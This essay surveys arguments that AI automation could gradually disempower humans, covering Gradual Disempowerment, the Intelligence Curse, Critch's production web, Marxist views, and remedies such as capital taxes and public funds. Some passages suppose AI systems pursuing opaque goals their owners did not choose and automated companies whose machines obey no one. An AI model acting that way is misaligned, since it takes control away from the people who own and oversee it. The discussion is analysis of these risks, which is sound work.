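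The least convincing step in the story is the one from cheap goods to the destruction of the environment. Human owners who could still give orders would be very unlikely to let their companies use up the oxygen. The story's explanation is that the companies' true objectives are "large and opaque networks of parameters" that nobody fully understands. It therefore combines competition that nobody controls with machines that pursue goals their owners did not choose. Technical safety work could prevent the failure in the machines' goals.

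### Losing influence gradually

*Gradual Disempowerment* describes a scenario in which less has to go wrong inside the AI systems themselves. Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, states and cultures serve people reasonably well because people deliberately steer them, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and because these systems depend on people to work, pay taxes and fight. In the United States, workers have received about 60 percent of national income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of it. We rarely notice this dependence because every society so far has had it.

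Each employer has good reasons to use fewer human workers. Software works without rest, and a company can run as many copies as it can afford chips for. Employers must pay payroll taxes on employees and obey minimum wage and safety laws, but they face few equivalent costs for AI. Students who expect machines to take over a job soon also have less reason to train for it, which leaves employers more reliant on machines.

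Kulveit and colleagues distinguish between relative and absolute disempowerment. In the relative case, people may be richer than today, perhaps living on shares or a basic income, but direct a shrinking part of the economy. In the absolute case, machine-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until many cannot afford necessities. Entertainment could still be nearly free, because computing would be cheap even where food was expensive.

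Kulveit and colleagues argue that people cannot rely on governments to protect them from the economy, because companies can use their wealth to influence governments and public opinion. They add that supporting citizens with state payments would shift power from citizens to the state, because citizens would no longer fund it.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such scenarios for assuming that technological progress will be uninterrupted. This objection matters because if AI stalled after learning 80 percent of tasks, people would still be needed for the rest and might be paid very well for them. But the scenario Kulveit and colleagues describe requires only that progress continue steadily, without sudden breakthroughs, until machines can compete in almost everything, and that governments fail to respond in time.

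Drago and Laine focus on politics and compare AI to oil, which can make a government rich without a productive population. They argue that states and companies look after people because people bring in money or can threaten their hold on power. AI that replaces workers removes the first reason. It may also weaken the second by giving governments better surveillance and autonomous weapons. They expect automation to start with the most junior jobs and move up through organisations, closing the usual route to wealth for people who don't already have it.

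### The Marxist account

*Inhuman Power* (2019), by the Marxist scholars Nick Dyer-Witheford, Atle Mikkola Kjøsen and James Steinhoff, treats the same future as a continuation of what capitalism already does. Employers compete by replacing workers with machines and using machines to control those who remain. Marx held that only human labour creates new value, while machines pass on the value that went into making them. On that view, full automation should remove the source of profit and so end capitalism.

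Dyer-Witheford and colleagues argue that capitalism could continue without human workers. A machine with general intelligence might do everything that makes human labour valuable to an employer, including creating surplus value, which is what workers produce beyond the cost of their own upkeep. They are therefore sceptical of left-wing hopes that automation alone will bring a life of leisure. They think ownership of AI is what matters, and they call for collective ownership won through political struggle.

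Readers who reject Marx's theory of value can still accept much of this. Trammell and Patel use conventional economics to reach a similar conclusion about ownership, though they would tax the owners rather than expropriate them. The sharper disagreement is over when workers lose control of the economy. Kulveit and colleagues mostly place that loss in the future, while the Marxists think workers already lack control and automation would complete the loss.

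### Which of these writers are longtermists

The charge that longtermists overlooked automated capitalism seems overstated. Kulveit and colleagues trace the concern back to Nick Bostrom, who in 2002 listed the slow erosion of human values by evolutionary pressures as an existential risk. In 2014 he imagined a thriving economy with nobody conscious to enjoy it, a "Disneyland with no children". Trammell has worked at the longtermist Global Priorities Institute. *Gradual Disempowerment* also applies a longtermist standard by counting a permanent loss of human potential as an existential catastrophe, even if people live comfortably.

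Critch and Krueger write for researchers worried about human extinction, but they explicitly do not argue that preventing it should override other moral priorities. *The Intelligence Curse*, by Drago and Laine, also does not rest on longtermism. It appeals to the freedom and living standards of ordinary people, which someone with no interest in the far future could care about. Dyer-Witheford and colleagues are not longtermists.

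A narrower version of the charge has better support. Critch complained that there was almost no overlap between the people doing technical work on existential risk and those studying how harm arises from interactions among many systems. Kulveit and colleagues similarly find that fears of misuse and sudden AI takeover have motivated most research on existential risk. Longtermists described automated capitalism early but, as with job losses, put much less effort into preventing it.

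### Do institutions serve people only because they need them?

*Gradual Disempowerment* and *The Intelligence Curse* both depend on the claim that institutions will stop serving people whose labour they no longer need. Pensions seem to contradict this claim. Governments already spend large sums on retired people, who keep much of their influence because they vote. Many countries also support severely disabled people and others who may never work.

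The reply is that today's workers have a reason to defend pensions, because they pay for them and expect to receive them. A state that neglected the old would anger the workers it depends on. No country has yet had an economy in which hardly anyone works, and the treatment of a minority who don't work is an uncertain guide to what would happen in one.

The legal right to vote does not depend on having a job either, and politicians who want to win still have to offer voters something. But elections need officials to count the votes and soldiers who will not help a loser stay in power. Human soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. If machines that obeyed the government replaced most of them, the right to vote would lose one of its protections.

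Property gives people another source of income and influence. A household with enough shares could live on the dividends, and the owners of automated companies would want courts to keep enforcing property rights. But this protects only people who own property, and even they may lose power. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, which began the industrial revolution with most of the advantages and still lost power to entrepreneurs.

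Countries that depend on oil or minerals are the closest thing to a test of this, since their governments can earn money without much help from citizens. Drago and Laine borrow a comparison by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Between 1995 and 2014, Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar resource income, a little over $8,000 per person a year, and each was under an autocrat who had ruled since the 1970s. Oman expanded public services rapidly, and child mortality fell from 159 per thousand live births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. Equatorial Guinea's president and a small circle kept the money, and infant mortality was still 109 per thousand.

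Eibl and Hertog attribute the difference to the threats each ruler faced. Rulers who feared a revolt provided public services to win support. So a government can serve people whose labour it does not need, but it may do so because it fears them. An autocrat with effective surveillance and autonomous weapons would have less to fear.

Norway is the most encouraging case. Its oil fund holds more than $1.7 trillion, over $300,000 per person, and its people are among the healthiest and best educated in the world. Drago and Laine note that Norway was already a stable democracy with honest officials when it found oil. They also cite a study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not.

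Norway still needs its workers, though. Oil provides only about 30 percent of government revenue, and most adults work. If the government paid out 3 percent of the fund a year, each person would get about $9,000, far below a Norwegian wage. Norway therefore shows that good institutions can survive a large income that owes little to most citizens' work, but not that they would survive if the country had no other income.

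The evidence best supports a weaker claim than Drago and Laine's. Needing people's labour is one strong reason for institutions to serve them. If that need disappeared, bad government would become easier and more profitable but not certain, especially in countries that are already democratic and whose citizens own much of the capital. The danger would increase sharply if governments also automated their armies and police, because people would lose the power to stop work and much of the power to resist at about the same time.

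### What an obedient model would not prevent

A model that obeys its owner perfectly could still help bring about automated capitalism, because its owner might tell it to cut costs. For example, a company that receives about 1 percent of consumers' spending could save $60 million a year by replacing workers who earn $100 million with machines that cost $40 million. The former workers may spend $100 million less, but only about $1 million of that would have gone to this company. The rest of the loss is an externality that falls on other businesses. Every company can have the same reason to automate, even if all of them would be better off with customers who earn wages.

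Critch and Krueger warn that learning how one person can safely direct one AI system could make matters worse in the short run, because developers would then release many obedient systems for different owners before anyone understood how those systems would affect one another. Reliable models are also easier to sell, so some technical safety work could speed up automation. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) likewise places much of the response in how society adopts AI and makes sure people can meet their needs, rather than in the model itself.

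Technical safety work would still be necessary, because a government cannot tax or break up an automated company whose machines obey no one. People who control their machines can change course. But even if this work succeeded, it would not determine who controls the machines or what those people want.

Automated capitalism changes the question of whether commercial incentives crowd out long-term safety concerns. The pursuit of returns would itself cause the harm, so a developer could spend a third of its budget on making models obedient without removing the danger. Research on how people can keep their influence also counts as long-term safety work, but it has even less commercial appeal than research on hidden goals, because customers don't buy AI agents to preserve the bargaining power of the people those agents replace.

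Some precautions conflict with one another. Restricting access to a powerful model, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, can keep it from attackers but concentrates economic power. Drago and Laine think locking down AI developers is the most likely way to cause the intelligence curse. They would rather invest heavily in defences, such as screening DNA orders for dangerous sequences and fixing insecure software, so that governments can safely let many people use powerful AI.

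### Taxing capital

Trammell and Patel think a steeply progressive tax on capital or capital income would be essentially the only way to keep inequality from becoming extreme after full automation. The tax would have to be global, because owners could otherwise move their machines to a country with lower taxes. Governments have never agreed on anything close to this. When Patel shared the essay, he admitted that he and Trammell "don't see an obvious solution".

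Albrecht objects that such a tax would hurt workers while they still have jobs, because savers would buy fewer machines and workers would produce less. The earlier example, in which a dollar of machinery at first earns 12 cents and capital per worker triples, shows how this could happen. If the government takes a quarter of the return, savers will insist on 5.3 cents before tax so that they still keep 4 cents. Capital per worker then grows by about 70 percent instead of tripling, and wages rise by 12 percent instead of 29 percent. The lost wages equal about 10 percent of the economy's original output, while the tax raises only 7.5 percent, so workers would be worse off even if they received all the revenue.

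The result depends on savers always demanding the same return after tax and on the machines still needing workers. As labour's share of income approaches zero, workers have less in wages to lose and the case for the tax gets stronger. A government could therefore do harm by taxing too early, but if it waits, the owners may become too powerful to tax.

### Sharing ownership

Citizens could instead own part of the machines, through a public fund like Norway's or shares in their own names. They would then gain as capital's income grew, without waiting for each year's budget. But a useful fund would have to own a large part of the economy, since even all of Anthropic, at $1.3 trillion, is worth only about $3,800 per American. Buying that much becomes more expensive as investors come to expect automation. The Windfall Clause would avoid the purchase, but only at companies that chose to sign it.

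People can also lose shares they own directly. In the 1990s the Russian government gave citizens vouchers for shares in state companies. Many sold their vouchers cheaply, and a small group of businessmen came to own much of the country's industry. A public fund prevents such sales but leaves the government in charge of everyone's income, the dependence that Kulveit and colleagues warn about.

Shareholders may also receive money without gaining control, as Anthropic's public shareholders do. Shared ownership would therefore address poverty more than machine management, unless the shares carried votes and their owners could understand what they were voting on.

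### Limiting automated companies

Governments could require that humans make important decisions, forbid AI systems to own property, or tax revenue from AI and use it to subsidise human work. Kulveit and colleagues consider all of these but expect them to be mostly stopgaps. The more a rule costs companies, the more they gain by evading it. A company could keep a human director who approves whatever the software recommends, and a country with strict limits could fall behind one without them. In Critch's version of the production web with detailed reporting rules, the rules fail in this way.

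Limits aimed at machine trade might be easier to defend than a general ban on replacing workers. For example, a rule that every company must have human owners who can shut it down would be a small burden while the machines are obedient. It would prevent an economy that nobody owns, but it wouldn't help people who own no companies.

Drago and Laine want developers to build tools that make people more productive, instead of agents that replace them, and to distribute those tools widely. A small business that can adapt a model to its own local knowledge may keep customers who would otherwise buy from a frontier developer. They concede that this is not a permanent solution, because machines will eventually do more and more tasks better without people. It is meant to give people time to acquire capital and pass laws while employers and governments still need them, but companies that sell agents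 to replace workers have little reason to wait.
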